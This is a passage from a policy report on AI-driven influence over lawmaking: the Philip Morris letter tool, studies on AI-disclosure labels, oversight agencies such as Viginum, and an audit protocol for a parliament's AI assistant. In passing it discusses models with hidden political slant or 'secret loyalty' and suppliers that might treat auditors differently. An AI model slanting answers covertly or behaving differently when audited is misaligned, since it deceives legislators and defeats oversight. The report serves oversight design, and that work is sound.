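Journalists had meanwhile found out how the tool steered its users. It offered 12 "important aspects" of the rules to choose from, and 11 of them produced arguments against stricter regulation, according to Génération Sans Tabac. Anyone who chose two or more therefore sent the Commission at least one argument against it.

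The ruling took nine weeks, which is fast compared with the other campaigns aimed at consultations. It came while the Commission was still working on the law, and a week before the deadline for the second part of the consultation, a questionnaire. But TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026) reports that the letters had already been submitted and that the committee could only recommend that Philip Morris stop advertising this way. TabakNee belongs to a foundation that supported the complaint. The complainants' lawyer points out that breaking the advertising ban is a criminal offence, but the committee is a self-regulatory body and cannot convict anyone.

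The lawyer also calls the decision a precedent for similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe, which is probably too optimistic outside the tobacco industry. The committee did not rule that a company must disclose when AI writes for citizens or put its name on the result. A heating manufacturer using the same tool would not have broken a tobacco advertising ban. Génération Sans Tabac adds that no single authority had jurisdiction over a campaign that ran in several countries at once, so opponents have to challenge it country by country.

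### Whether labels change minds

Labelling rules might not protect readers from persuasion even if everyone obeyed them. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments changed support by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much their support changed.

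Calling the model an expert may have offset some suspicion, so a plainer label might work slightly better. Still, the result makes sense, because the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, and an AI label doesn't show whether someone wanted to mislead. The warnings discussed earlier worked best when they identified the party a chatbot favoured, and they failed to protect people writing with a slanted autocomplete. Readers may resist persuasion more when they learn the motive behind it than when they learn how it was produced. If so, sponsor notices should protect them better than AI labels, though nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

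Labels can also make people doubt accurate content. In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, nearly 5,000 British and American participants rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. This differs from the Stanford result, perhaps because readers can weigh an argument but have to take a headline on trust. Officials also have to take citizens' accounts of their own lives largely on trust, so they might discount a true story about a damp flat because the tenant admitted using a chatbot to write it.

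Disclosure has a drawback for honest people too. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments in 2025 in which people who disclosed that they had used AI at work were trusted less than people who did not. But people lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use. Few of the situations were political, so it is unknown how much trust a legislator would lose by disclosing.

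### Those with most to hide

The main objection to disclosure duties is that they burden only honest people. A conscientious staffer who fills in the form loses some trust, while a covert campaign ignores the requirement. The Arizona findings strengthen this objection because they suggest that people are better off not disclosing as long as nobody finds out.

A legal duty changes that calculation by making concealment an offence. Let d be the trust a person loses by disclosing, e the trust lost through exposure, F the penalty for breaking the rule and p the chance of exposure. Disclosure is then the better choice if:

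p(e + F) > d

Suppose a member of parliament who conceals AI use loses twice as much trust if exposed as they would by disclosing it. With no penalty, disclosure would be the better choice only if the chance of exposure were above 50%. If random checks exposed only 10% of concealed use, the combined loss from exposure and the penalty would have to be more than ten times the loss from disclosure. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why voluntary guidelines, which carry no penalty and leave the chance of exposure close to zero, have achieved so little.

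Members are also more likely to declare AI use if doing so does not disadvantage their bills. Silveira e Silva says that a declaration should not stigmatise a bill, delay it or send it through a different procedure. But he also proposes that legislative advisers review bills with declared AI drafting before committees receive them, which would give members in a hurry a reason not to declare it. Choosing bills for review at random, whether or not they declare AI use, would remove that incentive.

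Declarations also give auditors something to compare with other evidence. Suppose legislators declare AI drafting for 4% of amendments, but a detector, corrected for its errors, estimates the true share at 12%. Two thirds of the use is then undeclared, and parliament can learn this without accusing anyone. About one in 12 of the amendments without a declaration (8/96) should have had one, so if clerks requested the drafting files for 60 of them, chosen at random, they would expect about five to be undeclared AI use. Researchers could also use the declared amendments to estimate a detector's sensitivity on real parliamentary texts. That estimate might be too high, because people who declare AI use have less reason to disguise it.

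Disclosure rules do not work on people whom the authorities cannot find. Nobody has identified the operator of the British vaping bots, and a foreign government will not file a disclosure. A duty to disclose is most useful for members, ministries, companies and registered lobbyists, who write most of the law and can be identified and penalised.

### A disclosure entry for one amendment

The IPU's advice to name the tool and version would have told Porto Alegre's committees little, because they needed to know about the 30 days. Silveira e Silva proposes a graded declaration that separates drafting legal text from research or spelling correction, in a form that people can search. An entry for an invented amendment based on the Porto Alegre case might look like this:

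| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Amendment | Adds a deadline for replacing stolen water meters |
| Tool | Name and version of the assistant, and the date of use |
| Task | Drafted the clause from two sentences of instructions; not used for the explanatory note |
| Substance the tool added | The 30-day deadline, which was not in the instructions; the member kept it after asking the water company how long a replacement takes |
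| Prompts kept | Three prompts and the full replies, stored with the clerk until the end of the parliamentary term |
| Human reviewer | A named lawyer, who replaced "may" with "must" |
| Outside source of text | A tenants' association supplied the second sentence |

The public would see the entry, but the prompts could stay private unless an auditor had grounds to ask for them, because prompts may reveal negotiating positions. The Italian guidelines already warn deputies not to put confidential strategy into public chatbots. The field for outside text applies whether or not AI was involved, because a lobbyist's clause needs the same scrutiny when a person wrote it.

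The most useful field is also the hardest to fill in accurately. A member who gives a chatbot two sentences and gets back a page may not notice which choices the chatbot added. It would help to have a second reader compare the instructions with the draft, which could take a few minutes for a short amendment. For a 200-page bill, the office would have to limit the comparison to definitions, deadlines, sums of money and penalties, where a small change can matter most.

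Disclosure also depends on somebody reading the entry. Silveira e Silva reports that the drafting office of the US House now offers members a service that puts finished text into the proper form without legal analysis, and that more than 200 bills and resolutions have gone through it. A declared deadline could pass through such a service as easily as a hidden one unless a committee member saw the entry and asked about it before the vote.

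## Oversight bodies and early-warning arrangements

A declared deadline, a disowned comment or a jump in a chatbot's refusals gives early warning only if somebody has the job of looking for it and the authority to make it public. Several governments run bodies that watch for manipulation of public debate. They concentrate on foreign interference in elections, so most AI influence on legislation falls outside their remit. But they have already had to decide what data to collect and how sure they must be before issuing a warning.

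| | Viginum (France) | Psychological Defence Agency (Sweden) | Election incident panel (Canada) | European Democracy Shield (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find hidden foreign operations in online debate | Find foreign information influence and prepare the public for it | Warn voters of serious threats to a federal election | Connect national bodies through a new centre |
| Data | Open sources only | Mainly open sources, plus other agencies' findings | Findings of intelligence agencies and police | What member states choose to share |
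| When it goes public | Formerly a political decision; a commission of magistrates now informs the public | The agency decides case by case | Only if a free and fair election is at risk | No common threshold |
| Independence | Part of the prime minister's services, with an outside ethics committee | Government agency that ministers cannot direct in individual cases | Five senior civil servants | Run by the European Commission; states join voluntarily |
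| Case | Fake websites attacking an opposition party, 2026 | The "Holiday" bot network, 2026 | False claims about an MP, 2021 | TikTok investigation, 2024, which predates the Shield |

### France's Viginum

France created Viginum in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. To qualify as such, an operation must meet four criteria: manifestly inaccurate or misleading content, deliberate mass distribution by artificial means, harm to the nation's fundamental interests, and a foreign origin. Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, told a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that only about 20% of operations invent something and the rest exploit true material (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 68*, 2026). The method of distribution therefore matters more than whether each claim is true.

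Until early 2026, Viginum could collect data only from social networks with more than 5 million visitors a month. A new decree removed that limit because some operations start on small platforms. It also lets staff keep data slightly longer. In return, the ethics and scientific committee gained more power to supervise data collection and now publishes an opinion on Viginum's annual report. *Catherine Jentile va intégrer le comité d'éthique et scientifique de Viginum* (Paquette, 2026) reports that the media regulator has a seat on this committee. Viginum still has no access to private conversations with chatbots.

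Before the local elections of March 2026, Viginum found a network of websites attacking La France Insoumise, a left-wing opposition party, and accusing some of its candidates of serious crimes. It reports that 21 fake Facebook accounts posted the same link within about a minute of midnight on 6 March, nine days before the first round. Few people saw the material. Google's Gemini had generated some of the images, but a shared internet address and other technical details exposed the network. These traces led to an Israeli company called Blackcore, but Viginum could not establish exactly what role the operators had played.

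The government published the technical findings in June, and Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu acknowledged that nobody knew who had ordered the campaign, according to Journal du Net's *Sébastien Lecornu alerte sur des menaces lourdes d'ingérences pour la présidentielle 2027* (2026). Publishing evidence that helped an opposition party is a sign of independence, though a weaker one because the party had already raised the alarm in public.

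Brillant said that Viginum could link an operation to a familiar group in six hours, but that identifying a new group could take two and a half months. Viginum normally lets an operation run so that it can trace the source. During the local elections it published early instead, in a bulletin that came out every Friday even when it had found nothing. Platforms removed fake accounts more readily than usual, perhaps because they knew a bulletin was coming.

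By October 2026, Viginum had found more than 100 operations aimed at the April 2027 presidential election, compared with four in the local elections and 25 in the European and parliamentary elections of 2024, according to Boursorama's *La présidentielle, cible privilégiée des ingérences étrangères*. Part of the increase may come from better detection and wider access to small platforms. The count also measures attempts, not influence. Brillant said no reliable tool for measuring influence exists and that views are a poor substitute. For example, fake accounts linked to Azerbaijan drew only a few dozen views in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, yet he thought they had probably hardened some pro-independence leaders' positions.

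France has changed who decides which threats to make public. In early 2025 Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said that going public was always a political decision (The Record, *Focus on Elon Musk's algorithms, not his words, says France's disinformation agency*). In July 2026 the government created a commission of three senior magistrates that will inform candidates, publish some threats and go to court if necessary (Public Sénat, *Avant la présidentielle de 2027, le gouvernement muscle son arsenal*). Ministers will therefore have less chance to withhold an awkward finding, but the magistrates depend on government services to share what they find.

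### Sweden and Canada

Swedish law bars ministers from directing an agency's decisions in individual cases, so the Psychological Defence Agency formally has more freedom to publish than Viginum has had. The Swedish agency also teaches the public to recognise manipulation. Before the general election of 13 September 2026, it ran a campaign called "Don't be fooled", with a guide to checking sources, according to TVN24's *Władze ostrzegają przed rosyjską ingerencją w wybory*.

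Two weeks before that election, the agency exposed a partly AI-run network it named Holiday. Its report, MPF (2026), describes about 1,200 accounts on X that together posted more than 50,000 times in 2025 and 2026. The agency believes that a state bought the network from a company in East Asia. If all the accounts were active throughout, each averaged only about two posts a month, too few to stand out by volume. TVN24 reports that the network was discovered during an exercise testing the central bank's resilience, so without that exercise the agency might have found it later or not at all.

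The day after the vote, the agency announced that it had seen no extensive coordinated activity related to the conduct of the election from the actors it follows. B.T.'s *Svenske myndigheder* (2026) reported this under a headline about no sign of foreign influence. The agency's statement was narrower and did not cover unknown operators. Two weeks earlier, the agency had itself described a foreign-bought network aimed at Sweden.

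The agency's head, Magnus Hjort, thinks people should ignore much of this material. One Russian method, known as Matryoshka, is to send fakes to journalists and fact-checkers so that they waste time on the fakes and publicize them, according to Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός στην Ευρώπη για ρωσική παρέμβαση στις εκλογές*. France took the opposite approach in February 2024, when it exposed the Pravda network, which Viginum calls Portal Kombat, after only 30,000 views in France. In Numerama's *« Il n'a jamais été question de donner la liberté d'expression aux bots »*, Brillant defended this as a way to prepare for the European elections and pointed out that a company in Crimea created 30 more sites a month later. The new sites justify warning other countries, but they also suggest that exposure did not deter the operator.

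In Canada, intelligence agencies, the federal police and the foreign ministry gather evidence of threats to elections, and during a campaign a panel of five senior civil servants decides whether to tell the public. In the 2021 campaign, false claims spread on the Chinese app WeChat about Kenny Chiu, a member of parliament who had proposed a register of foreign agents. The panel made no announcement, and Chiu lost his seat. A public inquiry later concluded that the claims might have affected the result in his district, but could not determine whether they had.

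The case shows the drawback of a high threshold, particularly when an operation targets one legislator with one bill. In the 2025 campaign, officials also gave weekly briefings and disclosed a WeChat operation concerning the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, that fell below the panel's threshold. French officials say they got the ideas of starting early, meeting routinely and publishing regularly from Canada. The Canadian panel makes announcements only during election campaigns, so it would not warn anyone about attempts to influence a bill that passes midway through a parliament.

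### The EU's plans and the American closures

The European Democracy Shield, a plan the European Commission presented in November 2025, includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where governments can share warnings, and a network of fact-checkers. Brillant had suggested a European "centre of excellence" nine months earlier, according to Agence Europe's *VIGINUM recommends creation of European 'centre of excellence'*. Detection will stay mostly national, which makes sense for tracing accounts but less so for campaigns that run in several countries at once, as Philip Morris's did.

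A shared centre could help with attribution. The EU's diplomatic service recorded 540 campaigns aimed at Europe in 2025, and linked 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It did not formally attribute the other 65%, though some used infrastructure that resembled Russian or Chinese networks. Sylvie Josserand, a far-right member of the French National Assembly, told the April hearing that the Shield could become a technocratic defence against voters. She also cited a finding that people in France spend just 0.16% of their media time on false information. That is a fair reason to demand a proportionate response, but the figure does not cover the undisclosed coordination that Viginum looks for.

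By contrast, the United States closed or cut back four federal units in 2025, within seven months of President Trump taking office.

| Unit | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | February | To free resources for other priorities and prevent abuse of prosecutors' powers |
| Election misinformation work at the federal cybersecurity agency | February | The agency had to return to its core mission |
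| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | April | It had helped to silence and censor Americans |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | August | It was redundant, and officials had used it to justify suppressing speech |

The complaint about censorship has some basis. Under President Biden, White House officials pressed platforms to remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, though the Supreme Court overturned their rulings without deciding that question. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, uses the episode to show how much power a government has over technology companies. But a unit can publish evidence of fake accounts without asking anyone to remove a post. When the government closed the units, it lost its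 ability to detect campaigns along with the opportunity to misuse that ability.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania went much further than publishing a warning. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled far lower, came first in the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign, and on 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election.

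The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of around $381,000 to influencers, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. They compared the campaign with Russian methods elsewhere but offered no public proof that Russia had run it. The court mentioned non-transparent use of AI among its reasons, but the evidence was mostly about coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendations. The case is therefore a weak example of influence by LLMs.

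Nobody knew how many votes the campaign had won, and the documents contained no estimate. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. If at least that many of his voters, about one in six, would have stayed at home without the campaign, it put him in the second round. The number needed would be lower if they would otherwise have voted for his rivals.

Later evidence was mixed. In late December 2024, the investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. The party said others had hijacked the campaign. Viginum published an analysis in February 2025, and Digi24's *Franța se teme de un scenariu similar celui din România* reports that the accounts had received instructions through Discord and Telegram channels. In September, Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu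 over an alleged coup plot and described a Russian campaign behind the election.

By then it was far too late to correct the decision. The authorities had barred Georgescu from the new election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, had warned that January that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, because voters cannot check it. The court may have been right about the manipulation, but more than nine million people had voted, and many of them had to take the court's reasons on trust.

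Nicolas Roche, the official who oversees Viginum, told the French hearing that his main concern was to avoid this situation. A public notice in mid-November, while the accounts were becoming active, would have done little harm if it had been mistaken. The annulment came after the votes had been counted, when every remaining option had serious drawbacks.

### Legal powers to get evidence

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can give regulators and researchers data that Viginum cannot collect. The act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess any risks to elections and public debate every year, reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study these risks, under detailed rules in force since October 2025.

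The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks less than two weeks after the Romanian annulment. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These powers are more useful for establishing what happened than for giving early warning, because companies write their own risk assessments and a data request can take longer than a bill spends in committee. Metaxa and Engler argue that two decades of research on social media show why outsiders should not depend on companies' data.

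The DSA only partly covers chatbots. A chatbot built into a large platform or search engine falls under that service's duties, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok. A stand-alone assistant is harder to classify, because the DSA was written for search engines and services that host users' posts. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well above the threshold for designation, but the duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. At the start of 2026 it was still considering whether to do so. Designating the search function might still leave out answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. A legislature's private assistant would have too few users to be designated.

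The French senator Laurent Lafon has proposed a new offence for AI providers whose models harm democratic debate through carelessness, according to Boursorama's *Ingérences étrangères : le Sénat se penche sur un projet de loi*. The offence would cover stand-alone assistants, but a court would need a standard for what counts as harm. Even auditors disagree about what a neutral answer is, so a duty to keep records and open them to an auditor would be easier to enforce.

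In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in December. The commitment implements a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. It is not settled whether the auditors will examine political influence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. An auditor could check that a company has a safety team and good security without testing how its model answers questions about legislation. To cover political influence, the standards would have to explicitly require political tests and access to system prompts and training records.

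### An auditor outside the executive

FAI doubts that the executive branch can be trusted to run such tests. Its agencies have every reason to look for a model that favours a foreign power or an AI company, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president. The executive also has a lot of influence over AI companies, since it buys their products, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon alone signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies.

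A company that wanted quick approval could guess what the government would like and bias its model accordingly, without being ordered to. FAI adds that the access evaluators need to check a model also gives them a chance to shape it. FAI proposes that Congress put a testing team in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or in a new body. In another version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

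This arrangement addresses the conflict of interest well, but it is still exposed to political pressure. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, and it could do the same to a testing team. The president appoints the head of the GAO, though for a single 15-year term and from candidates a congressional commission recommends. A majority from the president's party may also prefer not to know about a slant that favours the party. This problem is worse in parliamentary systems, where the government normally controls the majority.

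As a partial remedy, Britain requires the prime minister to get the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, by custom an opposition member, before nominating the head of the National Audit Office. A legislature could apply the same rule when choosing its AI auditor, fund the work for several years at a time and let a minority of members request a test. FAI also points out that congressional offices mostly use ordinary commercial products, so independent researchers can start testing those models now. These tests could detect a slant, but they could not rule out a secret loyalty.

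### An observatory and incident databases

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profit groups and international bodies that would collect evidence in a common format. Participants would share narrowly defined data in a form that protects users' privacy, and approved researchers could analyse it in a secure environment. Journalists and whistleblowers would add evidence missing from the technical signals. An impartial international body would investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use as evidence.

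The common format would be useful even without the rest. Viginum counts operations, Sweden's agency reports on networks and OpenAI bans groups of accounts, so nobody can add their figures together. A shared record could list the first sign, the date of detection, the number of real people reached and what remained unknown. Researchers could then calculate typical lead times instead of relying on a few famous cases.

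However, the proposal is about AI swarms, so its detectors would look for accounts that coordinate suspiciously. They would miss a popular assistant giving everyone slanted advice about a bill. An observatory covering AI influence more broadly would also need saved answers from regular model audits and warnings from legislatures. Schroeder and colleagues do not settle who would pay for the observatory. They describe a network outside government but call on governments to launch it. A government that funds an observatory can also threaten its budget.

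Incident databases are a cheaper option that already exists. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both recorded the Philip Morris campaign, so an official in another country could recognise the same tool if it appeared there. These databases mostly collect what journalists and campaigners have already found, so they are useful records of past cases but provide poor early warning. A rise in entries may also mean only that more reporters are looking. The databases would be more useful if legislatures and audit offices submitted cases themselves, including false alarms.

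### The danger of policing speech

A body that can tell voters which messages are manipulation has power over political debate. If ministers control it, they can publish findings about attacks on their allies and withhold the rest. Even an honest body may name innocent people by mistake. Schroeder and colleagues raise the same concern about their own proposals, warning that governments could use tools for countering manipulation to suppress dissent or help incumbents.

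Viginum's rules are meant to prevent this by limiting the agency to open sources, artificial distribution and foreign actors. Roche told deputies that the limit to foreign actors protects French citizens from mass surveillance of what they tell each other about France. The limits also exclude much of the AI influence that could affect laws. If a domestic company had arranged the comments on the Los Angeles clean-air rules in France, Viginum would have had no mandate over them. It would also have had trouble with Philip Morris's letters, because most came from real people. A slanted AI assistant in a legislator's office would be excluded too, because it distributes nothing to the public.

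Extending such a body to domestic campaigns would close that gap but make abuse more tempting. It would be safer to leave domestic cases to institutions that already have narrow powers. Without monitoring what citizens say on social media, a consultation's organisers can check whether senders are real, and a legislature's auditor can test the tools its staff use.

The French government is moving from exposing manipulation towards removing it. Its bill would let a judge quickly order the removal of manifestly inaccurate or misleading content spread deliberately and on a large scale, if it harms the nation's fundamental interests. A member of parliament quoted by Public Sénat points out that the procedure is not limited to foreign actors. The Senate narrowed the judge's power before approving the bill unanimously in October 2026, according to Boursorama's *Ingérences étrangères : le Sénat approuve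 un projet de loi jugé "trop limité"*.

Having a judge decide whether to remove content is better than leaving the decision to a minister, but the judge still has to rule on the content's truth within days, during a dispute. Publishing the evidence avoids most of this danger because the original message stays up and anyone can challenge the finding. An early-warning body should therefore have no power to remove content. Splitting the work among people who answer to different institutions also helps, with one group testing, another deciding what to publish and a third deciding whether to delay a vote.

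### A protocol for one contested bill

Suppose a parliament is considering a bill to raise the pension age, with 12 weeks between its introduction and the final vote. Members' staff use an AI assistant to summarise objections to the bill. The parliament's audit office asks the assistant 28 test questions a day. By the earlier calculation, this is enough to detect a rise in refusals from 10% to 20% by comparing one week with another. The office sends the questions through ordinary staff accounts, in case the supplier treats known auditors differently.

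| Day | Sign | Check | Who decides | What the parliament publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | None; the bill has just been introduced | Save 196 answers as a baseline | Audit office | The method, but not the exact questions |
| 21 | In the past week, refusals to explain objections have risen from 10% to 20% | Repeat the test for a week with new wordings; ask the supplier for its log of changes within three days | Audit office | One line in a weekly bulletin: a check is open |
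| 28 | The second test confirms the rise | Examine both tests and the supplier's reply | Three retired judges, within 48 hours | By day 30, the finding, the supplier's reply and what remains unknown |
| 31 to 35 | The finding is public | Staff redo briefings written since the change | Committee; a third of its members can demand one extra week of hearings | The decision and the reasons for it |
| About 90 days after the vote | None | Review every alarm, including false ones | Audit office | All questions and answers, with personal data removed |

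The first reliable sign comes on day 28, which leaves a lead time of 56 days, long enough to correct the briefings and hear the missing objections without cancelling anything. The judges decide only whether the evidence is good enough to publish, and have no say on the bill. If the second test finds nothing, the next bulletin reports that the check is closed.

The repeat test reduces the false alarms that frequent monitoring produces. Suppose the parliament also checks a sample of consultation senders and looks for coordinated accounts, and each of the three weekly checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 12 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. If a second test with the same error rate must confirm each alarm, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9975³⁶, or about 9%. This assumes that the errors are independent. They would not be if both tests relied on the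 same faulty baseline, so the audit office should collect a larger baseline where it has time.

Confirmation also makes the system less sensitive. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Running both tests again would raise this to about 87% but take two more weeks. In the last fortnight before a vote, the office would have to either publish a single result marked as unconfirmed or stay silent. The parliament should decide which in advance, because once the result is in, everyone will know which side it helps.

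Other warning signs would go to different people. If people deny sending the comments submitted in their names, the consultation's organisers should contact a larger sample of the listed senders and publish the result before the committee relies on the responses. If a draft declared as AI-generated contains an unexplained clause, a parliamentary lawyer should ask the sponsor about it within two working days. Evidence of a foreign network would go to the national agency, which has the expertise to trace it.

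Opponents of the bill could exploit the protocol by faking a clumsy campaign in its favour, hoping that the discovery would discredit the bill or delay the vote. A minority can therefore demand only one extra week, and only once. The published finding should also distinguish between who benefits from a campaign and who ran it, because investigators may still be looking for the operator long after the vote.
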